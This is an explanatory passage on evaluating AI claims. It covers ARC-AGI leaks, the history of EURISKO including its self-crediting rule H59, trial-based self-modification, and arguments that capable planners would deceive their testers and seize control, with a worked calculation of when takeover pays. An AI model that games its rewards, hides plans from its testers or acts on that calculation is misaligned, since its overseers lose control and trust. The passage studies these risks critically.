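HRM solved more than half of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles but sometimes failed on puzzles with a single empty cell. Ren and Liu found this by giving it nearly finished puzzles, including some with only one row missing. HRM often found the right answer and then changed it, and kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. Adding easier puzzles to its training fixed the problem, which suggests that HRM had learned to solve puzzles like those in its training set rather than Sudoku in general.

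A high score on ARC-AGI is evidence that a system can solve similar grid puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe the scaffolds they had seen by the end of 2025 as specific to one domain. Land did not claim to have built a general intelligence, and his result would be poor evidence for that claim.

#### Leaks

A model that has never seen the hidden tasks can still be familiar with the type of puzzle. ARC-AGI files represent colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. They can't tell whether anyone included it deliberately, or how much it raises scores.

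A scaffold built on such a model has the same advantage. Comparing the scaffold with the bare model on the same tasks partly corrects for this, because both have the advantage. Land's 20-point gain over GPT-5.2 is therefore better evidence about his own work than the 72.9% score is.

#### Who gets tested

ARC Prize can't test every system. For commercial models, it generally requires the company to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a business with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than one benchmark. For small teams, its board picks a few exceptional open-source entries after consulting a panel of academics. It chose HRM because the model was popular and unusual. The verified results are therefore not a random sample of small projects and are no basis for estimating how often such projects succeed.

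The tester's independence matters too. ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories whose models it tests. Under its policy, donors get no early access to hidden tasks and no say over results, and staff with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about it. An academic panel, which includes Melanie Mitchell, reviews the methods but not each result.

ARC Prize requires entries to be open source, so it will not verify a secret design or a score published without code, like Prothean's. Most projects that publish their code never get an ARC Prize score, so the lack of one is little evidence against them. Advertising a score while refusing to let any outsider run the program is a worse sign.

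Small teams can get independent tests without waiting for ARC Prize to choose them. Ren and Liu, and Roye-Azar and colleagues, were able to study HRM and TRM because the trained models were public. The imaginary programmer could publish the program and ask a stranger to write new tasks for it. With 50 tasks, the margin of error would be up to 14 percentage points either way, which is small enough to check a claim that a module raises the score from 40% to 90%. Checking a claimed gain of five points would require many hundreds of tasks.

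## Two self-improving designs and what happened when they were run

Outsiders could test HRM and TRM because the code was public. For about forty years, they could not test EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. EURISKO searched for new ideas and for better rules to guide the search. In 1981 and 1982, it produced fleets that won a national war-game tournament. Opponents saw the fleets, but Lenat kept the code to himself, so his account of the program remained a design-only claim.

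### AM, the program before EURISKO

As a doctoral student, Lenat wrote a program called Beings, in which about a hundred routines, each imitating an expert, worked together to write software. He first wrote out the conversation that would lead the routines to a well-known program for recognising arches, then gave each one the facts it needed for its part. Beings wrote the arch program perfectly but could do nothing else. In an interview for Johnson (1984), *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat said that knowing where you want to go "makes it too easy to get there". Anyone who prepares a demonstration on a single task can build the answer into the system in this way without meaning to cheat.

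His next program, AM (short for Automated Mathematician), had no target. It started with 115 concepts from set theory (the mathematics of collections) and a few hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. AM modified and combined its concepts, using the heuristics to choose what to try next. After it reached multiplication, a rule about studying the inverse of interesting operations led it to divisors. Another rule, to look for extreme cases, led it to the primes, which have only two divisors. It later arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, the famous unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

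After about 200 discoveries, AM began to run out of good ideas and produced concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10%.

AM's achievement is hard to judge. In *Evaluating AM*, Lenat (1978) wondered whether to judge it by its results, by the path it took, or by the distance between what it started with and what it derived. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls asking Lenat about that distance when they first met in the early 1980s: "What did you put in? What did you get out?"

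Lenat came to think that he had built more into AM than he had realised. *EURISKO*, his main paper on the later program, published in 1983, explains that AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. The program for "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" and get a definition of a new and meaningful concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produce ideas that mathematicians recognise. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change produced useful concepts much less often.

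He also played down AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM already had the concept of a *bag*, a collection that can contain the same item twice, and bags are a natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum.

### Rules that change rules

Lenat thought AM had failed because its rules were written for sets and did not suit the new fields it reached. He designed EURISKO to find new rules as well. It stored each rule, like any other concept, as a record with named *slots*, so one rule could examine and alter another. One slot, called Worth, held a score from 0 to 1,000.

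The program ran three loops, one inside another. It picked a topic, such as games, then a task within that topic, and then a rule that might help with the task. After each step it recorded what had happened and how long it took. Lenat gives an example of what this could do to a rule called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times, and another rule recommended generalising anything with such a record.
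2. EURISKO copied H12 and replaced an AND in its conditions with an OR, so that the copy would seem relevant more often.
3. The copy never turned out to be useful in any more cases, so EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a rule's conditions.
5. It gave each new rule only a limited chance of being followed, and recorded the results. In the end it kept the rule about AND and OR and a version of one other.

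For years, changing the rules almost always produced useless or harmful ones. Each rule originally had an IF part and a THEN part, some of them more than a page of code. Lenat's team gradually split these parts into many specialised slots, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce valid rules. EURISKO eventually added some kinds of slot itself, but people had done most of the work of making its rules easy to improve.

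#### What it found

In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and examined a thousand new concepts. It rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat says people who inspected them later agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new rules. None was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, and Lenat suggested this was because too many great minds had already searched those fields.

He considered microchip design more successful. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, advised the team, and EURISKO combined regions of metal and silicon into three-dimensional devices. It quickly produced several well-known components, including a standard transistor, because these were "short sentences" in the vocabulary the team had given it. AM got a similar advantage from Lisp. A rule favouring symmetry then led to a new device that performed two logical operations at once. About one candidate in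 500 was interesting. Lenat's paper describes the device but gives no measurements from a manufactured chip. Johnson mentions another EURISKO design, a memory cell that would have worked most efficiently on a Möbius strip, a one-sided surface.

EURISKO was much worse at improving itself. Lenat had stored its main loops as editable concepts so that the program could rewrite them, but he reports that this "always resulted in bugs". The program found that one Lisp equality test was faster than another and tried substituting the faster one in its own code. A few of these substitutions helped, but most were errors.

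#### A rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what the rule was doing so well. When they watched it run, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard the team added. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. On another occasion, EURISKO produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. That rule happened to be one of the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

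Any program that rewards rules for being listed as discoverers, and lets rules edit the list, can produce a rule like H59. A careful reader might have noticed this in the design, but Lenat, who knew the design better than anyone, learned of the problem only by running the program.

### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO is famous mostly because of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 features, with roughly ten options for each, and a fleet can have up to 100 different ships. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins.

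Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts from the game's rules by hand and gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run their own computer model and concluded that a fleet of about twenty giant ships was best. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new rules. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000.

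The result was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle against twenty conventional ships, the numbers went like this:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | EURISKO's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a EURISKO simulation in which a lifeboat survived round after round. The rules allowed damaged ships to withdraw for repairs, so a player who was losing could leave the tiny ship in front, repair everything else and start again. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained this tactic to his opponent, who did some calculations and surrendered. Most earlier opponents had also given up quickly.

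Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that such tricks would be little use to a real navy.

For 1982 the organisers banned repairs and made other changes, and they announced the final rules only about a week before the event. Lenat entered a new fleet, this time fast and unarmoured, and won again. He told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

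#### Whose victory was it?

The tournaments were independent tests of the fleets, because the opponents wanted to win and Lenat did not choose them. One victory could have been luck, but two under different rules are hard to explain that way. But neither victory showed how much of the work EURISKO had done.

Lenat let EURISKO run overnight, sometimes on several computers. Every morning he removed the rules he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win "60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", an impression not based on any measurement, and said that neither could have won alone. According to him, the program produced all the innovative designs, and he recognised the importance of some that it had rated too low.

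Some evidence favours EURISKO. Lenat's starting fleet looked like everyone else's, and the winning fleet was different in almost every way, so the process produced something he had not put in at the start. But he mentions that a similar, less extreme fleet took second place in 1981. If the player who entered it had no such program, which seems likely, a person could find the main idea without one.

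Lenat argued that systematic or random search would have been hopeless. He was right that nobody could try every fleet, since a single ship with 50 features and ten options for each has about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. But a much simpler program could have made random changes to its best fleet so far and kept any version that won. Lenat does not report trying this in *Traveller*. He says that in a separate simulation of animal evolution, random changes led almost nowhere while changes guided by rules brought rapid progress. That is the right kind of comparison, but he gives no figures, and the problem was different.

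Separating the contributions would require running EURISKO without the morning edits and the simpler program with them. Each concept in EURISKO had a slot naming the person or rule that had created it. Counting those names would help but would not be enough, because the count would miss everything Lenat had deleted, and rules could falsify credit, as H59 had done.

### The critics and Lenat's reply

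Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, the earlier program, as a case study in how AI researchers report their work. They objected that much of the field built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left other researchers with no stable base to build on. They wrote that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were "somewhat obscure".

Lenat had already drafted a reply to such criticism. The draft, found among his files (Lenat 1982), answers an article by "H&R" that was almost certainly an early version of theirs. He said he strongly agreed with the article's moral and only wished the critics had dissected somebody else's program. He admitted some sloppiness but argued that his thesis couldn't have been too sloppy, because the critics had correctly guessed the answers to many of their own questions.

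Lenat conceded that the 243 rules listed in the thesis did not match the code one for one, which matters to anybody who hoped to rebuild AM. He had often merged several rules into one large block, so the code had about 150, some of them very big. He also wrote that the details the critics found obscure were central to how AM worked, because they concerned writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. He regretted having called some of this code a "hack". He said the word referred to knowledge about programming in his version of Lisp, and that none of it was specific to mathematics or steered AM towards particular results, but readers could not check this without the code.

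The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a reply, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, directly after the critique. They wrote that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than expected, and that the difficulty had shown them why AM succeeded. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. If AM changes two lines of Lisp and a mathematician recognises the result as prime numbers, some of the meaning may come from the mathematician. Wishful mnemonics raise the same problem. The reply's explanation of AM's success is plausible, but others still need to be able to repeat the experiment.

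Other researchers complained about this too. In a 1981 letter to Lenat, *Your Paper on Heuristics*, Bobrow wrote that one of Lenat's papers contained so much advertising that its results were hard to find. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a success because it behaved in new and interesting ways, but a "methodological failure" because nobody did follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Ritchie noted in *Learning from am* (1991) that very little later work had built on AM, apart from Lenat's own.

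### The proposal to rebuild EURISKO

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post by a LessWrong user in Russia, proposed an open-source version of the program. The user knew of no one who had confirmed Lenat's results and asked whether EURISKO might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. Lenat's morning edits make that a fair question. The post was too pessimistic in one respect, because Haase had reimplemented some of Lenat's work in the 1980s while designing a program called Cyrano.

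Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was glad that Lenat had never published the code and thought that rebuilding EURISKO would be no service to humanity. He argued that a self-modifying AI would be safe only if it changed itself precisely, which would require a precise theory of intelligence. EURISKO modified itself ad hoc, keeping whatever worked. Yudkowsky called this a path that "leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough". He added that EURISKO itself was only a first step and had not gone far enough to be dangerous.

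Several people replied that a limited working copy could teach researchers something. One said that human brains also came from trial and error, and that a weak program like EURISKO would be another example of how intelligence can work. Another suggested that playing with small self-modifying programs might give people ideas for the precise theory Yudkowsky wanted. A third pointed out that computers were also a first step on this path, and nobody could undo their invention.

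Some participants were unconvinced. One had once thought it useful to study ad hoc attempts at AGI but now considered them a probable dead end, "even for destroying the world". Others disagreed about secrecy, arguing that withholding the program might mainly hinder careful people if reckless people could rebuild it anyway.

Lenat's results partly support both sides. EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its own main loops always failed, so a faithful copy on the computers of the time would have been very unlikely to improve itself without limit. H59 is a real example of what worried Yudkowsky, a self-modifying program that raised its own score without doing the work. But his objection is about where such research leads, so EURISKO's weakness doesn't refute it, and H59 doesn't show that the research ends in catastrophe.

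The plan also had a practical problem, because rebuilding the program from Lenat's 1983 paper would have required a lot of invention. After someone found the paper and put it online, one participant read for half an hour and still could not make out the main loop, although the paper does describe the three loops. A copy's success or failure might have been due to what the new programmers invented, so either result would have been weak evidence about the original.

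### The code turns up

Lenat died in August 2023. He had said in his last decades that he had no copy of either program. That November, a programmer known as White_Flame was discussing AM online and remembered that Lenat had told readers of his thesis where to find the code at Stanford, adding, "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" Because "AM" is impossible to search for, White_Flame searched for the file names.

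Doug Lenat's files were in SAILDART, a public archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's old computer files. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame explains that a password had protected them until Lenat's death. They included the source code for both programs and files related to *Traveller*. Another programmer, seveno4, soon had EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system it was written for. The *EURISKO* repository by seveno4 gives the steps for compiling and starting the program, but no results from running it.

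Getting old code to run settles less than it may seem to:

| Old claim | Does a successful run test it? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO was a real program | Yes | Already done |
| Its rules could rewrite other rules usefully | Only partly | A record of many runs, with the new rules scored by outsiders |
| It came up with the winning fleet designs | No | Runs from the original starting fleet under the 1981 rules, with nobody editing |
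| Its contribution was about 40% | No | Runs with and without editing, compared with a simpler search program |
| Its chip designs were valuable | No | Engineers simulating or building the devices |
| AM worked because Lisp suits mathematics | No, since this concerns AM | The same kinds of change applied to definitions written in other languages |

The *Traveller* tests might be difficult even with the code. Lenat's files come from different dates, and a saved version may already contain rules from earlier runs, including some he had approved or corrected. A test that started from such a version would give EURISKO part of the answer. White_Flame thought the code might be complete but described it as dense and often uncommented.

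If EURISKO failed to find a good fleet without help, the tester would also need to rule out a missing file or a wrong setting. A success from a clean start would be easier to interpret. It would show that the program could do what Lenat described, although not that it had done so in 1981.

### Replacing proof with trial

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, has the kind of precision that Yudkowsky wanted. It may rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, drops the proof requirement and evaluates each change by testing the new version.

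The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help may therefore miss some helpful changes.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. Suppose EURISKO could keep a rule only after proving it useful, and "useful" meant having a high Worth. H59 would have qualified, because writing its own name on other rules' discoveries did raise its Worth. To exclude H59, Lenat would have had to define usefulness in terms of the discoveries themselves, which is much harder. The proof would also need an accurate mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. Nobody can yet write one for a large language model's replies, so the imaginary programmer could not require proofs for the self-rewriting module, which depends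 on such replies.

Trial is practical, but it gives up the guarantee that every accepted change is an improvement. Suppose the programmer's system solves 40% of tasks of a certain kind. The module tests each rewrite on 50 new tasks, tests the old version on another 50, and keeps whichever scores higher. It will accept about 46% of rewrites that make no difference.

The programmer could require a rewrite to solve at least ten more tasks than the old version. Only about 3% of useless rewrites would pass, but about 92% of rewrites that raise the true success rate from 40% to 45% would fail. Testing on more tasks would reduce both kinds of error but cost more.

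Even a larger test can miss a harmful change if it doesn't measure the harm. For example, a rewrite might improve the score and also remove a check that stops the program from deleting files. In the original design, a proof could rule this out if the goal and assumptions covered the user's files, but the trial version would catch it only if someone had thought to test for it. Someone who announces a "Gödel machine" that accepts changes by trial therefore can't cite Schmidhuber's proof requirement as evidence that the changes are safe.

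## Judging danger from theory, before there is a system

Testing requires a running program and can detect only the harms that somebody thought to measure. For most software, these limits are a reason to test more. Some researchers argue that testing will never be enough for an AI system that plans far ahead better than people can, because such a system could pass every test and still be dangerous. If they are right, people have to judge the danger from the design, before anyone builds the system.

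### Planners that pass their tests

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, made this argument in the journal *Science*. They were most worried about agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to get more of it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build an agent that plans over long periods far more effectively than people do.
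2. They give it the goal of maximising its reward, but keep the power to withhold the reward.
3. The agent then has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop, if it ever gets the opportunity.
4. Until then, it has an incentive to deceive them, because people who noticed the danger would stop it.
5. Tests are therefore unlikely to reveal the danger.

An example with invented numbers shows how the third and fourth steps fit together. Suppose an agent that complies will collect 100 more days of reward before its operators shut it down. If it tries to seize control, it will collect 10,000 days if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 5% chance of success, an attempt yields 500 days on average, so the agent should try. If the chance is only 0.5%, the average falls to 50 days, and the agent should comply and wait for a better opportunity. An agent that counts only the next 50 days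 should comply in both cases, which is why the argument is about long-term planners.

A test of the long-term agent is either uninformative or unsafe. If testers keep the agent in a sealed system, where an attempt to seize control would almost certainly fail, they will see good behaviour whether or not it is dangerous. A test that gives it a realistic chance of seizing control could reveal the truth, but the testers may find out too late.

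Suppose an observer thinks an agent has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If 99% of safe agents and 20% of dangerous ones pass a test, a pass should lower that estimate to about 17%. But if dangerous agents recognise the test and 99% of them pass too, the estimate should stay at 50%.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable planners of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They write that rules for AI should account for systems "that cannot be safely tested".

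The second step is open to doubt, because a program trained with rewards may pursue something other than reward, such as whatever happened to earn it during training. Cohen and colleagues reply in effect that this changes little, because they think long-term planners in general have an incentive to thwart human control. An agent with almost any long-term goal will achieve less of that goal if someone switches the agent off.

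The last step depends on how capable the agent is. An agent that can't tell a test from real use, or can't work out what its testers will do next, has no way to hide, so ordinary tests still catch many faults in weaker systems. Testers could also look beyond behaviour, for example by reading an agent's written reasoning or examining its internal calculations. If they could reliably find a hidden plan that way, they wouldn't need to give the agent a chance to carry it out. But the method would have to work on a system that was trying to defeat it.

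The proposed controls also have practical limits. A government can control resources only if they are scarce or easy to find. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, but nobody can observe those sequences until the agent runs. If a dangerous planner needed only a few ordinary chips, neither controlling resources nor regulating actions would stop someone from building the first one.

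### A brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, defends an old scenario that most of his colleagues consider very unlikely or already refuted. In it, a small group builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to *superintelligence* (AI that is much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field) with hardly any warning. Byrnes thinks a few chips would be enough for this.

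Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He also believes that language models don't have it and never will, but he doesn't argue for that in the post and says he could be wrong.

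He expects training to take about a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². One gaming graphics card might be enough, but he thinks researchers would more likely use about ten data-centre chips. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, ten would finish in about 58 days. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the run would cost about $28,000.

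Byrnes also expects very little research between the first impressive result and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, forecasts millions. A language model quickly gets close to human level by imitating human writing, but it is then unclear how to improve it further. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. In Byrnes's view, most of the work is getting such a system to do anything impressive, and a system that can reach human level needs only a little more research and training to surpass it. He expects the whole change to take at most two years. By then, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, so knowing what the giant data centres were doing would help governments only slightly.

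An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, years after they could have been invented, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

#### The role of compute

The brain is proof that some learning system can do what people do, but not that the first version people build will be efficient. In a long reply under the post, a commenter focuses on this and expects researchers to have a weak, wasteful version of the new algorithm before they have a good one. Anyone with a large cluster of chips can make up for the waste with more computing. So more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will probably have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

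If the first useful version is a thousand times less efficient than Byrnes expects, the $28,000 run costs $28 million, which a large laboratory could afford but a group in a basement could not.

#### Gradual progress

The commenter also doubts the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it still took many years of research. Programs for chess and Go took many years to pass through the range of human skill. Even for AlphaZero, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with imitation, or with language models, to get something useful earlier, which would give the world some warning.

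Byrnes had partly anticipated this argument. He wrote that for progress to be gradual, something must let the new systems do impressive things but keep them short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He couldn't see what that would be. The commenter's answer is efficiency, which takes time to improve. Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps, so the brain must consist of many parts that were useful by themselves. Someone objected that a person who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place.

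The compute reply seems the stronger of the two, because it holds even if the new algorithm is as simple as Byrnes believes. But it mostly concerns who would build the system first, and gives no reason to think the system would be safe. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about timing: if language models stop improving, large laboratories will try existing alternatives and run the best one in the data centres they have already built.

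The post also estimates how soon a new approach might arrive, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. One form of the rule is:

chance of still waiting after t more years = T / (T + t)

T is the time since the last comparable advance. The Transformer design behind today's language models appeared nine years before the post, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The rule treats the present as a random moment in the wait between advances. Even an advance as big as the Transformer might not be enough for AGI. As with Laplace's rule, the estimate depends mostly on the assumptions.

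None of this identifies a particular project. Byrnes expects the dangerous algorithm to look obscure and unimpressive until shortly before the end, and thousands of harmless projects look that way too. If there were a 10% chance that one of 10,000 small groups would succeed in the next decade, and we had no way to tell the groups apart, each group's chance would be 1 in 100,000.

### Whether present systems are informative

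Both arguments are about systems that do not exist yet, and *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), a forum post, argued that existing systems tell us very little about them. (*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want.) The author agreed that the language models of the time gave no sign of hidden plotting, and thought they would stay safe even if developers made them a thousand times larger. But people had been afraid of AGI, a system that understands the world and pursues goals in it as people do. The only known examples of such systems are people and some groups of people, who often deceive and fight one another over small differences in values. The author concluded that the lack of scheming in language models shows only that they are not AGIs.

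The author believed that one limitation both kept language models safe and kept them from making great scientific discoveries. Anyone who removed it to get a more capable system would remove the safety too, perhaps without noticing. A researcher who has good reasons to think a type of program is safe could make one small change to the design and still believe it is safe, although the reasons no longer apply. Lavin and colleagues guard against the same mistake with a rule that a deployed system returns to an earlier readiness level when a component is changed.

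Critics made two objections. First, an AI system no smarter than a person could be extremely useful if it were cheap and a hundred times as fast, so safety research on systems of roughly human ability matters even if it doesn't carry over to superintelligence. Second, a language model might become very powerful without being able to plan in secret. It produces text one piece at a time, and the calculation behind each piece may be too short for elaborate plotting. If so, the model would have to write its plans down, where people could read them.

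One critic put the chance of this at around 15% for an AI able to automate research. Another thought it was much higher, because the designs that are efficient to train can do only limited reasoning in each step. A third agreed that honest, readable reasoning would help greatly, but said developers were not on course to get it by default.

The critic who gave the 15% estimate also called "nearly no data" overstated, because researchers can learn something relevant by deliberately building small models with a dangerous tendency and studying them, even if watching an ordinary chatbot reveals little. The author conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but stood by the main claim that an AGI need not share the limits of today's systems.

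That narrower claim is reasonable. But a single program that cheats, as EURISKO's rule H59 did, is enough to show that such programs can cheat, while a hundred that don't cheat show much less about a program with a different design. The author's reassurance about larger language models is also out of date. It assumed that the training setup would stay the same, but since 2024 developers have also had models reason at length before answering. A later section describes what agents built on such models have done.

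#### Karnofsky's objection

The post's argument also creates a problem for its author. If a language model is too different from an AGI for us to learn much about AGI from it, a human may be too, because people's motives come from evolution and upbringing, and an AGI might have neither.

Karnofsky had raised a more general objection in 2012, in the post that prompted FinalState's reply. He thought the Singularity Institute's picture of the danger was much more specific than it looked. The Institute assumed the system would be an agent, but developers might instead build a tool that only displays answers. When nobody knows the design, a prediction of disaster has to rely on several assumptions like this one. If there are five, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33%. He also doubted that safety theory developed so far in advance would be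 relevant to the system people eventually built.

The multiplication is correct only if the danger depends on every assumption. Cohen and colleagues' argument relies on fewer assumptions than most, because it covers any sufficiently capable long-term planner, however it works inside. It has also turned out to be easy to turn a tool into an agent. A base model that only produces text is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but it becomes an agent when a scaffold carries out the commands in that text, as the imaginary programmer's scaffold does.

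### LeCun's design for controllable AI

Critics have more to work with when someone publishes a design. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was at the technology company Meta when he published one, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It is a position paper, a sketch of a system that would learn more as animals and people do. LeCun's slides from April 2022 show the main modules, which would choose an action roughly as follows:

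1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module gives those states a score for "discomfort".
5. The actor looks for the sequence with the least discomfort.

One part of the cost module, the *intrinsic cost*, contains built-in drives such as hunger (a low battery), pain (damage), curiosity and pleasure in human company. Another part, the *critic*, learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be impossible to change, by learning or from outside, so that the system could not drift towards bad behaviour. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes examines LeCun's claim, made in his paper and in public, that such a system would be controllable, steerable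 and kind.

The built-in drives can conflict, so what the system does depends on how much each of them counts. Suppose a robot has two drives, hunger and an aversion to human pain, and must choose between two ways to recharge:

| Plan | Hunger | Human pain | Total | Total if pain counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for someone to recharge it | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unplug a patient's machine and use the socket | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

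The robot unplugs the machine if the weights are equal and waits if pain has double weight. If its pain detector misses the patient, the second plan scores 0 and the robot chooses it whatever the weights are. Making the drives impossible to change would preserve this mistake.

#### Byrnes's critique

Byrnes objects first to the selfish drives. A robot that avoids hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and a curious one has a reason to avoid owners who might keep it bored. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity would not solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give the system reasons to gain resources and stay switched on. Byrnes quotes Stuart Russell, one of Cohen's co-authors, on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The system may also need curiosity to learn at all.

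His other objection is that the paper describes the kind drives in only a few phrases, and nobody knows how to write them as code. He had to guess what LeCun meant. He supposes that people would watch video from the robot and score each frame for things like human joy, praise and pain. Developers would then train a model to predict the scores, freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost.

A robot with this model might get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. The robot also searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find situations that the model misjudges. The critic has the same weakness, because it has to judge plans unlike anything the system has tried. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of making a learned model reliable against inputs chosen to fool it.

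One commenter thought Byrnes had misread a detail, and that the intrinsic cost would use the world model's internal description of events instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the scoring model more reliable, but people would then have to label internal states they could not easily understand. Those states would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that the safeguards and the people overseeing the system could keep up. That commenter thought the model might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time, which would be a serious drawback for a system meant to learn like an animal.

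*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes further changes to the design. It also argues that the design is worth studying even if nobody builds it, because researchers need practice at finding faults in safety proposals, including ones written by AI. People who receive designs from hobbyists with chatbots could benefit from the same practice.

A defender of LeCun could say that every part of a position paper is vague. Byrnes answers that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and put off the question of whether it would care about people, we would want the work to stop until they had an answer. That is a good reason to do the safety research first. His critique also shows that the published design gives no good reason to believe the safety claim. It doesn't show that a finished system would be dangerous, because LeCun might have had in mind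 better drives for making the system kind than the ones Byrnes guessed.

Later work has tested other parts of the design. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a world model trained on video. It can guide a robot arm by choosing the movements whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. This is evidence that a machine can plan with a learned world model. But a person supplies the goal picture, and the arm has no built-in hunger, curiosity or empathy. Its success is therefore not evidence either way about whether such drives would keep a more capable system under control.

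### Correcting for a flawed argument

Every estimate in this section depends on an argument that could contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very unlikely disasters. One of their examples was the physicists' assurance that a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would not destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

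P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

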